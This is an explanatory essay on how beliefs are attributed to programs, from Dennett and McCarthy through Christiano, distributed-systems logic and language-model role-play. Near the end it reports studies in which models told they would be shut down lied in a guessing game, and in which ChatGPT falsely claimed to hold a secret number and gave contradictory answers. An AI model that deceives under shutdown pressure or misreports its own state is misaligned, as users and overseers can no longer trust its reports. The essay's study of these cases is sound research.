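# Attributing beliefs to a computation at competing levels of description

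## What it means to say that a computation believes something

To attribute a belief to a computation is to say that a running program, or the machine running it, takes something to be true. People do this all the time. A network engineer says that a server thinks its client has disconnected, and a chess player says that the machine knows its rook is in danger. The same machine can also be described without mentioning beliefs, as a mass of atoms obeying physical law or as a list of instructions being executed. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers have asked what rule leads from those descriptions to a statement about belief, and what follows when two sensible rules disagree.

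The standard example is a chess-playing computer. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent could predict its next move, and distinguished three stances. An opponent who takes the physical stance predicts the move from the actual state of the hardware and the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits until the machine prints a reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to track, and people mostly use the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as a machine that doesn't respond because it is unplugged. An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the materials and relies on what each part is for. Someone who has the program can follow its instructions to find the move, provided that nothing malfunctions. An opponent who takes the intentional stance credits the machine with information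 about the board and the goal of winning, and predicts that it will make the most rational move given both. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance remained practical against the best chess programs of the day, which had grown too complex for their own designers to follow.

An intentional prediction depends on exactly what information the opponent credits to the machine. Dennett's examples include information about the opponent, such as that the opponent cannot see four moves ahead or has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Changing those assumptions may change the most rational move. For Dennett, it is only a small step from "the machine has the information that *p*" to "the machine believes that *p*", and from its goals to its desires. He regarded doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs as misplaced, because he had claimed only that ascribing them yields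 explanations and predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can take all three in turn, as opponent, redesigner and repairman.

The stances differ in their level of description, meaning the vocabulary they use to describe the system. There are more than three levels because the design stance covers several. The smallest parts in a design-stance description might be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. In the 1980s, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, named the top level the knowledge level. A description at this level mentions only what an agent knows and what its goals are, and a principle of rationality connects the two to its actions. Data structures and algorithms belong to the symbol level underneath. For a chess program, knowing that the black rook is under attack is part of the knowledge-level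 description, while the number held in a certain array is part of the symbol-level description.

John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, pointed out that beliefs and goals relate to the level below them differently from how a program relates to its circuits. A programmer who wants to know what a program will output can ignore the flip-flops, because the values of the program's variables determine the output. A description in terms of beliefs and goals is always incomplete, and one cannot fully predict the behaviour it covers from it, even when the underlying circuits are deterministic. People can therefore argue about which beliefs to ascribe in a way that nobody argues about the value of a variable.

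A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1; a weather program might have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. Two people can use the same sentence to express beliefs in different propositions. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, imagines one person in London on Monday and another in New York on Wednesday, each of whom would say "it's raining". They believe different propositions because their beliefs concern different places and days, but the sentence is enough to explain why each took an umbrella. McCarthy wrote of machines as believing sentences, in a language that the person ascribing the beliefs chooses for convenience, and he did not suppose that the machine stores any such sentence.

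An ascription procedure is a rule that assigns beliefs to a computation. The beliefs it assigns to a given system, often together with goals, form an interpretation of that system. Much current interest in the subject comes from language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers look for beliefs both in what these models write and in their activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input.

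### McCarthy's thermostat

The simplest worked case is a thermostat described by McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". It turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. McCarthy ascribed only three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and each corresponds to one state of the device. The only goal he ascribed to it was that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of that phrase belongs to the language of the person ascribing the belief.

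McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, and that he offered the example partly as a provocation. His serious argument concerned programs. He gave six reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when someone has its complete listing and could in principle simulate everything it will do. The program's momentary state may be hard to observe, and the available facts about it may be easiest to put in terms of belief. The simulation may run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs may support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would deliver. The beliefs may be easier to grasp than the code. They may also be closer to what the designer had in mind, so that a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look for the lines that produce it. Finally, they may be the clearest way to state how one program differs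 from another. All six reasons have to do with human limits. Ascribing beliefs helps a little in this way even with thermostats, because the same three beliefs apply to models that measure and represent temperature by quite different mechanisms.

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle criticises McCarthy's claim about thermostats. Searle calls it an all-time favourite among exaggerated claims made for the computer, and repeats McCarthy's list of the three beliefs as though that were enough to refute it. Repeating the list doesn't quite refute the claim, because McCarthy called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it expresses about a person. Someone who rejects the thermostat's beliefs ought to say what information is missing. Searle had a different kind of answer, an argument about whether running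 a program can ever amount to understanding. That argument concerns what belief is and doesn't address whether the ascription is useful.

Whether a system has a belief is a separate question from whether that belief is true. McCarthy's own heating system provides an example. One day it was too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or perhaps the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. A plumber found that a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. Both diagnoses were wrong because they ascribed a false belief to a thermostat that did not have it. But a thermostat in a cold draught may well believe, falsely, that the room is too cold, and someone who says so describes it correctly. Saying that the thermostat believes Napoleon lost at Waterloo would misdescribe it, even though Napoleon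 did lose there.

McCarthy wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes sentence *p*, and then asked what makes a whole assignment *B* good. A good assignment matches what people would expect the machine to believe, even if those beliefs are false. His criteria are loose. The machine's beliefs should include the obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways as observations and messages come in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe whatever it asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying. If two assignments explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so stones are assigned none.

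The criteria leave some decisions to the ascriber's purposes. McCarthy wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, because the person who comes to repair it will find the ascription helpful. But this ascription depends on treating the thermostat as a broken control system rather than a mere collection of parts, and nothing in the parts themselves requires us to treat it that way.

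### Four ways to read beliefs off a program

Criteria of this sort can be used to evaluate a proposed ascription of belief, but they do not provide a way to find one. In *Towards formalizing universality*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) wanted to define what it means for a question-answering system to be better informed than another computation. This required a way to ascribe beliefs to any computation, and he described four such procedures by example. They are meant to clarify what "believes" could mean, not to be run on real software.

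The first approach is to encode questions in some format, feed them to the program and take its answers as its beliefs. If a system replies to "are there infinitely many twin primes?" with "probably, though it's hard to be sure", then that counts as its belief about twin primes. Christiano noted that this goes wrong for a Spanish speaker questioned in English and for anyone who answers dishonestly. A more careful version treats the answers as evidence and looks for the beliefs about underlying facts that would explain them. Even a liar's answers are then informative, but only to someone who has worked out what the liar wants.

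The second approach is to assume that the program is trying to achieve something and work out what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its move in a given position may show that it believes a certain line of play is won for Black, or that it holds some general rule such as "a pawn is worth three tempi" (a tempo is the time it takes to make one move). This reverses the intentional stance by inferring beliefs from behaviour instead of predicting behaviour from beliefs. A familiar difficulty is that behaviour constrains beliefs and desires jointly, so whoever uses this procedure must supply the goal. In Dennett's example, unless a man wants to stay dry, his standing under a tree does not indicate that he believes it is raining.

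The beliefs an interpreter attributes to a program can depend on the goal they attribute to it. In Christiano's example, one interpreter reads a chess program as trying to win, and another reads it as trying to look like a human player. Suppose the program reaches a position where a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in nine moves, but it makes an ordinary recapture instead. On the first reading, it must have missed the mate, so it mistakenly has a low credence in "the sacrifice wins". On the second reading, it believes that a human in this position would recapture, which is very likely true. Its credence in "the sacrifice wins" could then be anything, and could well be close to 1, since an imitator of human players has good reason to avoid a move that only a machine would find.

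More games would help to separate the two readings, and the program may be doing something else. Christiano did not try to choose. He thought that different procedures would assign different beliefs even to a particular human, and he did not want to claim that there is a single answer to what that person "really" believes. He could allow many candidates because he wanted a question-answering system that does better than all of them, including the crazy ones.

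The third procedure attributes beliefs based on what the output depends on. Let *C* be a program that outputs 1 when given the number 113327, which is prime. *C* knows that 113327 is prime if it would have output 0 had the number been composite. If it only *probably* would have output 0, then *C* knows that the number is probably prime, meaning it has some credence below 1. *C* doesn't need to have a goal or answer questions in any language. Its output doesn't need to mean "prime" to anyone, as long as it varies with whether the number is prime.

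The fourth applies one of the others to a program's behaviour under a particular condition, or to one part of the program. If a bilingual question-answering system gives different answers in Spanish and English, one can ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it in each language. Many programs also contain a routine that arranges data in memory so that the rest of the program can fetch it quickly. If it makes sense to interpret the routine as optimising the layout, then it has beliefs about how the program will use the data. Those beliefs might concern nothing outside the computer, even if the whole program forecasts the weather.

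Christiano required only that a procedure be "reasonable", and he called that word the biggest source of informality in his definition. The idea is that the ascription must not do the "hard work" itself. If a program only copies a chess position from its input to its output, a perverse procedure could run a strong chess engine on the output and attribute the engine's findings to the program as beliefs, even though the program did none of the analysis. Cases like this are easy to reject, but a general boundary is harder to state because every procedure does some work, if only to translate numbers in a memory into English. Christiano relied on his list of examples instead of a rule.

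In the discussion under the post, a reader asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that one could say so, and could equally attribute to it fixed beliefs about which operations will please God. Such extra beliefs are not a problem for his definition, because a program is hard to outperform only because of the work it does to make its beliefs accurate. The reply is fair given his purpose, but it doesn't help determine what an adding program believes, since it allows nearly any belief to be attributed to the program.

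### Knowledge as what holds in every indistinguishable state

The third procedure resembles an older and more exact one in the theory of distributed systems, which are networks of processors that cooperate by sending messages. Designers of these systems routinely reason about what a processor knows. For example, they say that once the sender of a packet receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) set out to make such statements precise in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

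They begin with the set *R* of all possible runs of the system, where a run is one complete execution. A point is a pair (*r*, *t*) consisting of a run *r* and a moment *t* in it. At each point, each processor has a view, which is some function of the messages and events it has observed so far. Two points are indistinguishable to a processor if its view is the same at both. Processor *i* knows φ at (*r*, *t*) exactly if φ holds at every point in *R* that is indistinguishable to *i* from (*r*, *t*).

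Before the acknowledgement comes back, the sender's view is the same whether the network lost the packet or the packet arrived and the acknowledgement is still on its way, so the sender does not know that the packet arrived. After the acknowledgement comes back, the packet arrived in every run that fits the sender's view, so the sender knows that it arrived. As in Christiano's third procedure, a state of the machine carries knowledge of a fact because the machine would not have been in that state if the fact had been otherwise. Halpern and Moses avoid this counterfactual by listing the alternatives in advance.

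In their opinion, there is no unique "correct" answer to what it means for a processor to know something, so the definition involves choices. For some applications, one might say that a processor knows only what appears explicitly in its database. Even within their own scheme, the view could be the processor's whole history, its present local state, the contents of its memory, or just the position of its program counter. A processor never forgets if its view is its whole history, but it can forget if its view is its local state, because when two different histories lead to the same state, it no longer knows which of them happened. How much a processor knows at a given moment therefore depends on which view the analyst chooses.

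The set *R* is also a choice, and it can matter more than the view. Suppose that *R* contains only runs in which a thermostat's sensor works. Then whenever the thermostat is in its "too cold" state, the room is too cold, and the thermostat knows it. If we add one run in which the sensor sticks while the room warms up, the thermostat can be in the same state when the room is warm. It then no longer knows that the room is too cold, even when its sensor works. Engineers sensibly choose *R* to fit the faults they care about, so what the thermostat knows depends on a model of what could go wrong.

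The definition also implies that whatever a processor knows is true, because the actual point is always among those the processor cannot distinguish from it. To allow for error, Halpern and Moses describe a looser assignment, called an epistemic interpretation, which gives each processor at each point a set of facts that it "believes". The only condition is that a processor with the same history must always have the same set. Any rule that determines a component's beliefs from what it has observed meets this condition. An epistemic interpretation is a knowledge interpretation when none of the beliefs it ascribes is ever false, so the two differ only in the second sense of accuracy, truth about the world.

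### Too many beliefs

The definition is still flawed, because it ignores how long it would take to derive one fact from another. Suppose that a processor knows *p*, and that *p* logically implies *q*. Then *p* holds at every point that the processor cannot distinguish from the present one. Since *q* holds wherever *p* does, *q* also holds at all of those points, so the processor knows *q*. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state it in two parts: agents know every logical consequence of what they know, and they know every tautology.

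Mathematical truths make this worse. That 113327 is prime holds at every point of every run of every system, so under this definition every processor knows it, even one with a single constant view that cannot tell any two points apart. The thermostat knows it too, as does a program that prints 0 for every input. Indistinguishability works well for facts that could have been otherwise, such as those about packets and room temperatures, but it fails on the kind of fact that Christiano's program was supposed to know. It also implies that a processor storing the product of two large primes "knows" both factors, though much of cryptography assumes it does not. Halpern and Moses acknowledged the problem. Their definition ignores a processor's computing power and does not require the processor to be aware of what it knows, and they noted that for some purposes a definition would have to take computing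 power into account.

The intentional stance leads to the same conclusion by a different argument. Dennett argued that ascribing beliefs to a system doesn't help predict its behavior unless one also supposes that it believes what follows from them, because otherwise nothing rules out that it will do something utterly stupid. For example, to predict that a mouse that sees a cat to its left will go right, one must suppose that the mouse believes there is a cat to the left, believes that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, and draws the conclusion from these two beliefs. A perfectly rational system would draw every such conclusion and believe every truth of logic. Real systems fall short, and Dennett allowed that experience may show where. But each correction for these failures makes intentional prediction more cumbersome, and after enough of them one is predicting from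 the design stance.

In later work Dennett recommended starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards as circumstances require. Jago objected that nobody has said how to make the revisions. Without them, the method predicts that any student who wants to answer correctly will do very well in a first-year logic exam, and that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic believes all the theorems. Jago considers using a measure from the logician Jaakko Hintikka to describe how far a given reasoner falls short. It counts how many quantifiers ("for every", "there is") a sentence can nest inside one another before the reasoner starts to make mistakes. This leaves the reasoner infallible about every tautology that has no quantifiers, however long. It also assumes that a reasoner is equally competent on every topic, but a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may follow very intricate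 arguments there and miss simpler ones elsewhere. Counting the steps of justification behind each belief fails for the same reason. Jago instead proposes that an agent believes at least what it has judged to be so, and at most what those judgements commit it to.

Logicians have other repairs, but the problem is still unresolved; *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes it as a matter of balancing idealisation against the real reasoning powers of humans and computers. Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches. In the first, the modeller lists the sentences that the agent knows. In the second, the agent knows a sentence if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence holds in every world it considers possible. In the third, the agent can consider impossible worlds, in which some tautologies are false. In the fourth, the agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes",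 "No" or "?", and it knows the sentences that get a "Yes". They review a theorem that the four are equally expressive in the sense that, for any finite set of sentences, each has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. This equivalence fails if the agent must consider at least one world possible. A framework this flexible does not determine which sentences a given machine knows, so the modeller must find that out some other way.

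Of the four approaches, the algorithmic one comes closest to describing the machine. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* uses it to separate implicit knowledge, defined by possible worlds, from explicit knowledge, which an agent can derive with its own deduction rules. Applied to a program, the approach resembles Christiano's first procedure, in which a question goes in and an answer comes out. The same problem about time therefore arises again. An algorithm that factors a large number by trying every divisor will eventually output "Yes" for the correct factors, but this may take billions of years.

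Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, proposes that a system knows only what it can work out efficiently. In complexity theory, that means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. His example is the largest known prime at the time, 2 to the power 43,112,609, minus 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that one" picks out exactly one prime, and a program could find it in a number of steps with a known upper limit, but nobody could beat the record by announcing the phrase. Aaronson's explanation is that people had an algorithm that produces the record-holder's digits in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, while nobody had a provably correct algorithm of comparable efficiency for its successor. By this standard, a system knows the sum of two long numbers but, given the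 factoring methods known in 2011, not the factors of a large product. The standard does not tell an interpreter which of the things a program could efficiently work out it has in fact worked out.

### If 113327 had been composite

Christiano's third procedure seems to do better on this point. A program that prints 1 for every input does not know that 113327 is prime, because it would have printed 1 in any case, whereas a program that checks for divisors does know. But this test depends on what the program would have printed if 113327 were composite, and nobody can make a prime number composite. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes an empirical test of the same form. A computer steers a go-kart into a right-hand turn, and at the last moment the experimenter freezes the world and swaps in a left-hand turn. The kart handles the new turn badly because it has already partly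 committed to going right, and this inflexibility counts as a sign that it had accumulated knowledge about the original turn. The swap may be impractical, but it is clear what it would involve.

In ordinary logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so "if 113327 had been composite, *C* would have output 0" is true, and it stays true with 1 in place of 0. To do better, one must say how much else in arithmetic changes if 113327 is composite. Suppose that *C* tries every divisor up to 336. Dividing 113327 by 7 gives 16189 with remainder 4. For 7 to be a factor the remainder must be 0, which requires changing the product of 7 and 16189, the rules of subtraction, or something else. *C* uses the same arithmetic to divide, count through the divisors and decide when to stop, so if too much changes, it does not run at all. If only that one remainder changes, *C* outputs 0, but the person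 telling the story chose that change to get that result. Christiano said that he was not clear whether the idea could be made precise.

McCarthy's account of counterfactuals makes the one about *C* true, but only by assuming what the procedure was supposed to establish. On his view, counterfactuals get their meaning from a simplified theory that treats part of the world as a set of separate quantities, so that one can be changed while the others are held fixed. For example, two ski instructors might disagree about whether a pupil would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees. They can settle it by watching a film, without imagining an entire alternative world, because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight are separate variables. For *C*, the simplified theory would have one variable for whether the input is prime and another for the output, with the second depending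 on the first. The counterfactual is true and ordinary in that theory, but anyone who adopts the theory has already decided that *C* is a primality tester.

The obvious solution is to leave 113327 as it is and run *C* on other numbers. If *C* outputs 1 for primes and 0 for composites across a large sample, its output depends on primality in a testable sense. This also gives a meaning to "probably would have been 0". A quick test that goes back to Fermat raises 2 to a certain power and checks the remainder. Every odd prime passes, but so do a few composites, the smallest being 341 (11 × 31). A program that relies on this test outputs 1 for 113327 and would catch nearly all composites of similar size, so one could attribute to it a credence slightly below 1 that 113327 is prime. How far below depends on the sample, since the test rarely errs on six-digit numbers as a whole but always errs on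 a list of its known failures. The program is the same in both cases, so the interpreter has to say which sample its credence should reflect.

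## When one computation contains several believers

So far the difficulty has been to say which beliefs a program has, assuming that the program itself is the believer. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano also describes a program for which it is unclear who the believer is. The program answers questions about the world by setting up a physical situation, using a model of the dynamics to compute what will happen, and working out its answer from the final state. A search through many candidate programs selected this one because it answered past questions correctly, and that record is the reason to expect its simulations to be accurate. As an extreme example, Christiano supposes that it simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob.

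An interpreter can find three kinds of belief here. The first kind is about atoms, such as the belief that a certain copper atom will be two metres from the door at 9:20, which the interpreter can read directly from the program's memory. The second kind is about Alice and Bob, such as the belief that Bob is standing at the window. No variable in the program holds that belief, and Christiano assumed that some reasonable procedure would ascribe it. The third kind is Alice's own beliefs. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated Alice remembers where she put things and goes back to look for them, so an interpreter has much the same grounds for ascribing beliefs to her as to anyone else. Christiano did not discuss her beliefs, but he allowed interpreters to ascribe beliefs to any part of a computation, and her simulated brain is part of this one.

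### A key in Bob's pocket

Suppose that the program is simulating a real office and that its simulation matches what happens there. At 9:00 Alice puts a key in a drawer and leaves. At 9:10 Bob takes the key and puts it in his pocket. Alice comes back at 9:20 and walks over to the drawer. If someone asks the program where the key is at 9:20, it answers that the key is in Bob's pocket, so it has a true belief about the key. Alice falsely believes that the key is in the drawer. An interpreter has therefore found a true belief and a false one about the same fact in a single run of the program.

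These ascriptions do not conflict as long as the interpreter keeps track of who holds which belief. An interpreter who pools them has the computation believing that the key is both in the pocket and in the drawer, and McCarthy's criteria would count that inconsistency against the whole assignment. Even if the simulated Alice can only think about simulated keys, while the program's belief is about the real one, Alice is still wrong, because the simulated key is in the simulated pocket.

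The program also believes that Alice believes the key is in the drawer. This belief is true, and it lets the program predict where she will look. The same pattern in her simulated brain therefore supports both Alice's false belief about the key and the program's true belief about Alice. Her mistake should not count against the program's accuracy. If the simulated Alice knew where the key was, the program would wrongly predict that Alice would go straight to Bob.

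The interpreter also cannot combine the two believers' credences into one. Suppose the program runs the simulation a hundred times with slightly different starting positions for the atoms, and Bob takes the key in ninety of the runs. The program's credence that the key is in Bob's pocket is then 0.9. Alice is nearly certain in all hundred runs that it is in the drawer, and in ten of them she is right. Averaging their credences would give a number that predicts neither where the key is nor where Alice will go.

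### Finding the people among the atoms

To ascribe any belief about Alice, Bob or the key, an interpreter has to relate facts about atoms to facts about people. Christiano proposes searching over bridging hypotheses, which are proposed mappings from facts at a low level of description to facts at a higher one. He imagines the searcher as a Bayesian, who gives simpler hypotheses a higher starting probability and then raises the probability of those that made the evidence more likely.

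The search for the key might begin with a simple candidate mapping, in which the key is the rigid lump of brass atoms with teeth along one edge. Applied to the simulation, this mapping implies claims about the office that the interpreter can check against independent evidence, such as a camera recording of an empty drawer at 9:20. A mapping becomes more probable when it explains high-level facts that were not used to choose it. People also know that a key is in one place at a time and does not leave a closed drawer by itself. The mapping gains support if the lump obeys these constraints throughout the simulation, because an arbitrary assignment of atoms to objects would break them almost immediately. The interpreter could also move the lump's atoms and check that everything else changes as it would if someone had moved a key, which is the idea behind causal abstraction.

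The interpreter can use the same method to identify Alice's beliefs, but the constraints now concern minds. For example, someone who wants a key tends to look where she believes it is. Suppose a pattern in the simulated brain appears when Alice puts the key away, persists while she is out, and leads her to the drawer when she returns. The interpreter then has some reason to map the pattern to the belief that the key is in the drawer. This assumes that she wants the key, so the method faces the old problem that behaviour constrains beliefs and desires jointly.

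Christiano hoped that finding a bridge would not be much harder than finding the low-level model. The search selected that model because it explained high-level facts, such as the answers to past questions. The model must therefore already encode part of the correspondence between atoms and those facts. A program that has correctly answered many questions about keys contains some routine for finding keys among atoms, and an interpreter could start from that routine. The argument is weaker for subjects on which nobody tested the program. If all of its past questions were about air temperature, it needs only a routine that averages over the motion of molecules, which would not help an interpreter find Alice, let alone her beliefs. Christiano also said that inferring all the beliefs implied by a dynamics model is not trivial.

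He also considered a program whose reasoning is much less familiar than physics. It forecasts whether the stock market will go up today by filling in a square table of numbers, *A*. Among all the tables that satisfy a list of constraints, it picks the one with the largest log determinant (a single number computed from the whole table) and outputs the entry in the top left corner. Nothing in the program says what the rows and columns stand for. The bridging hypothesis is that each row *i* stands for a proposition *X*(*i*), which has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and that

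*A*(*i*, *j*) = E[*X*(*i*)*X*(*j*)],

the probability that *X*(*i*) and *X*(*j*) are both true. *X*(0) is the proposition that the market will go up, so the corner entry *A*(0, 0) is the probability of a rise. The constraints now make sense. For example, if *X*(*i*) and *X*(*j*) together imply *X*(*k*), the program requires *A*(*i*, *j*) to be no larger than *A*(*i*, *k*). Probability theory requires this too, because whenever *X*(*i*) and *X*(*j*) are both true, so are *X*(*i*) and *X*(*k*). Under this mapping every entry in the table is a belief, including entries about matters on which nobody has ever checked the program.

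A Bayesian would still need a reason to trust those other entries. Christiano suggested that the real world might tend to be in situations that the mapping matches to tables with large log determinants. This would explain both why the program's table respects the constraints and why its forecasts are good, and it may be a simpler theory than treating these as separate facts. He hoped this simplicity would favour a mapping exactly when people would accept the mapping on reflection. He called the discussion speculative and said he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that really applied to such cases.

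### Persons and their parts

Philosophers usually treat belief as a relation between a subject and a proposition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ahmed (the subject) hopes (the attitude) that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life (the proposition). Belief is another such attitude, so an ascription is incomplete until we say who or what holds the belief.

With humans, it is usually obvious who holds a belief, but parts of a human brain also carry information. In 1969 Dennett distinguished the personal level, at which people believe and want things, from the subpersonal level, at which scientists describe what goes on inside them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, while her visual system still represents one as longer. We don't say she holds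 contradictory beliefs, because she doesn't use her visual system's representation when she reasons about the lines or bets on their length.

A similar test separates the program from Alice. The program uses her false belief to predict where she will walk, but not to answer where the key is, so the belief is hers alone. But the comparison fails in another respect, because a visual system and the routine that arranges data in memory are each less than a person. The simulated Alice is at least a detailed copy of a person, inside something that may not be a person at all, so being part of a larger system does not make her beliefs subpersonal.

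### Twenty questions

Language models raise the same problem in practice. If a model is continuing the story of the key and the text so far ends with "Alice said that the key was in", a good model gives a high probability to "the drawer". Considered as a next-token predictor (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model has a true belief about how the text continues, while Alice, a character in the text, has a false belief about the key. This difference is easier to overlook when the character is a helpful assistant, because the assistant is supposed to say what is true.

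The next-token predictor and the character are two candidates for the believer. A third is the trained model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the same in every conversation. People who attribute beliefs to the trained model usually mean beliefs about the world, such as that Paris is the capital of France, not about text. A fourth is the conversation thread, the chain of computations that produces a single conversation.

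Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommended talking about the characters a model plays. They described the model, together with the procedure that samples tokens from it, as a simulator. In their view the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, but a character can appear to have them to the extent that the simulator plays the part convincingly. They imagined a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and says that France are the champions. A person who said this would be making an honest mistake, but they explained the model's answer as a simulator playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. They focused on base models, which have not yet been trained further to become a particular assistant.

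They also doubted that a conversation always contains one definite character, and argued by analogy with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This couldn't happen if it had settled on an object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the observation into a classroom exercise and compares it to a variant of the game described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

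Alice's belief about the key exists in her simulated brain whether or not anyone asks her about it, so there is something to find with a bridging hypothesis. By contrast, the model's claim to be thinking of an object may correspond to nothing until the object's name appears in the text. Shanahan and colleagues noted that this is easy to fix, for instance by letting the model record an object in a monologue that the user does not see.

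Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved this point as a theorem and tested it in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the model is hosting Hangman, the board shows "_a_e", and both "game" and "cake" fit everything so far. The player guesses G. If the secret is "game", the model must fill in the first blank, and if it is "cake", the model must say there is no G. But a model whose only input is the public conversation gives the same distribution of replies in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. The proof assumes that either word might have been the secret. It would not apply to a model that always picked "cake", because the model's weights would then fix the secret without any hidden memory.

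In the tests, models without a private memory rarely gave consistent answers about a secret they were supposed to be keeping. A simple program played four turns of Hangman with a model, and the researchers then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, using five candidates that fitted the clues, including the word just revealed. A run passed if the model confirmed only that word. The researchers did the same with a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. Across fifty runs per model and game, four open-weight models without a private memory passed between 2 and 26 per cent of the time. Some denied every candidate, including the one they had revealed, and others confirmed several. When the system kept the models' hidden reasoning from turn to turn, they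 passed 82 to 98 per cent of Hangman runs. The largest Qwen3 model passed all of them when it could keep a short private note instead. Even with memory, a smaller Qwen3 model never passed more than 20 per cent of the illness games.

An interpreter has more evidence when a model writes its choice down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) designed a version of 20 questions in which the model picks an object from a short list and has to state it in a separate field of every reply. The researchers then branched the conversation and asked about a different object in each branch. In the plain game, none of the three models ever denied every object. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42 per cent of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27 per cent, while GPT-4o never did. The researchers called this deception.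 But the model fills in the field afresh in each branch, so their measure doesn't distinguish a character that lies about its object from one that switches to another object when asked about it. It also leaves out games in which a model confirms two objects.

In a more recent test, on 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games with ChatGPT Voice. In each game, ChatGPT was to choose a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, for each guess, report how many digits were in the right place and how many belonged elsewhere in the number. ChatGPT said every time that it had chosen a number. In every game, its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns, so that none of the 27,216 possible numbers fitted them all. In one game, its first six answers were consistent only with 73685, but when the player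 guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT said in one game that it had forgotten, and in the other four it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers.

Five games on one account are a small sample, but the result is worse than the 2023 picture predicts, since the answers should at least have agreed with one another. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that has no number and always gives an answer that fits at least one remaining number, so it never contradicts itself. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as against an honest host. A conversation can therefore be perfectly consistent even if the speaker lacks the belief it professes.

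Whether an assistant has a belief about its own secret number depends on the system around the model as well as on the weights. Some newer interfaces keep a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so the model can look up a number it wrote there earlier.

### Chalmers on threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers sets aside whether language models have real beliefs. He says that a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if one can interpret its behaviour, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes *p*. He borrows this definition from interpretationists, philosophers who think that this is all there is to belief, but he doesn't endorse their theory. He grants that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has quasi-beliefs about the layout of an apartment if it carries a map. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra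 Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the term therefore leaves the important question open, but Chalmers introduced it for that purpose, so that he could ask what has the quasi-beliefs.

According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chalmers looks for something that takes in the user's messages and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really has the quasi-beliefs it seems to have, and forms a single system. He arrives at the thread by ruling out other candidates. The model doesn't fit because it is an abstract mathematical function, doesn't change during a conversation as the user's interlocutor seems to, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware doesn't fit either, because a data centre may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines, and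 each machine handles many conversations at once. That suggests a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines are used. But a service may switch models partway through, for example from a fast model to a slower one that reasons at length, and the user still seems to be talking to the same interlocutor.

A thread survives such a switch. A thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before, meaning that it receives the earlier instance's conversation history as context. Chalmers compares this relation to memory. He favours psychological views of personal identity, on which memories and other mental connections make someone the same person over time, and the thread is the nearest equivalent for a language model.

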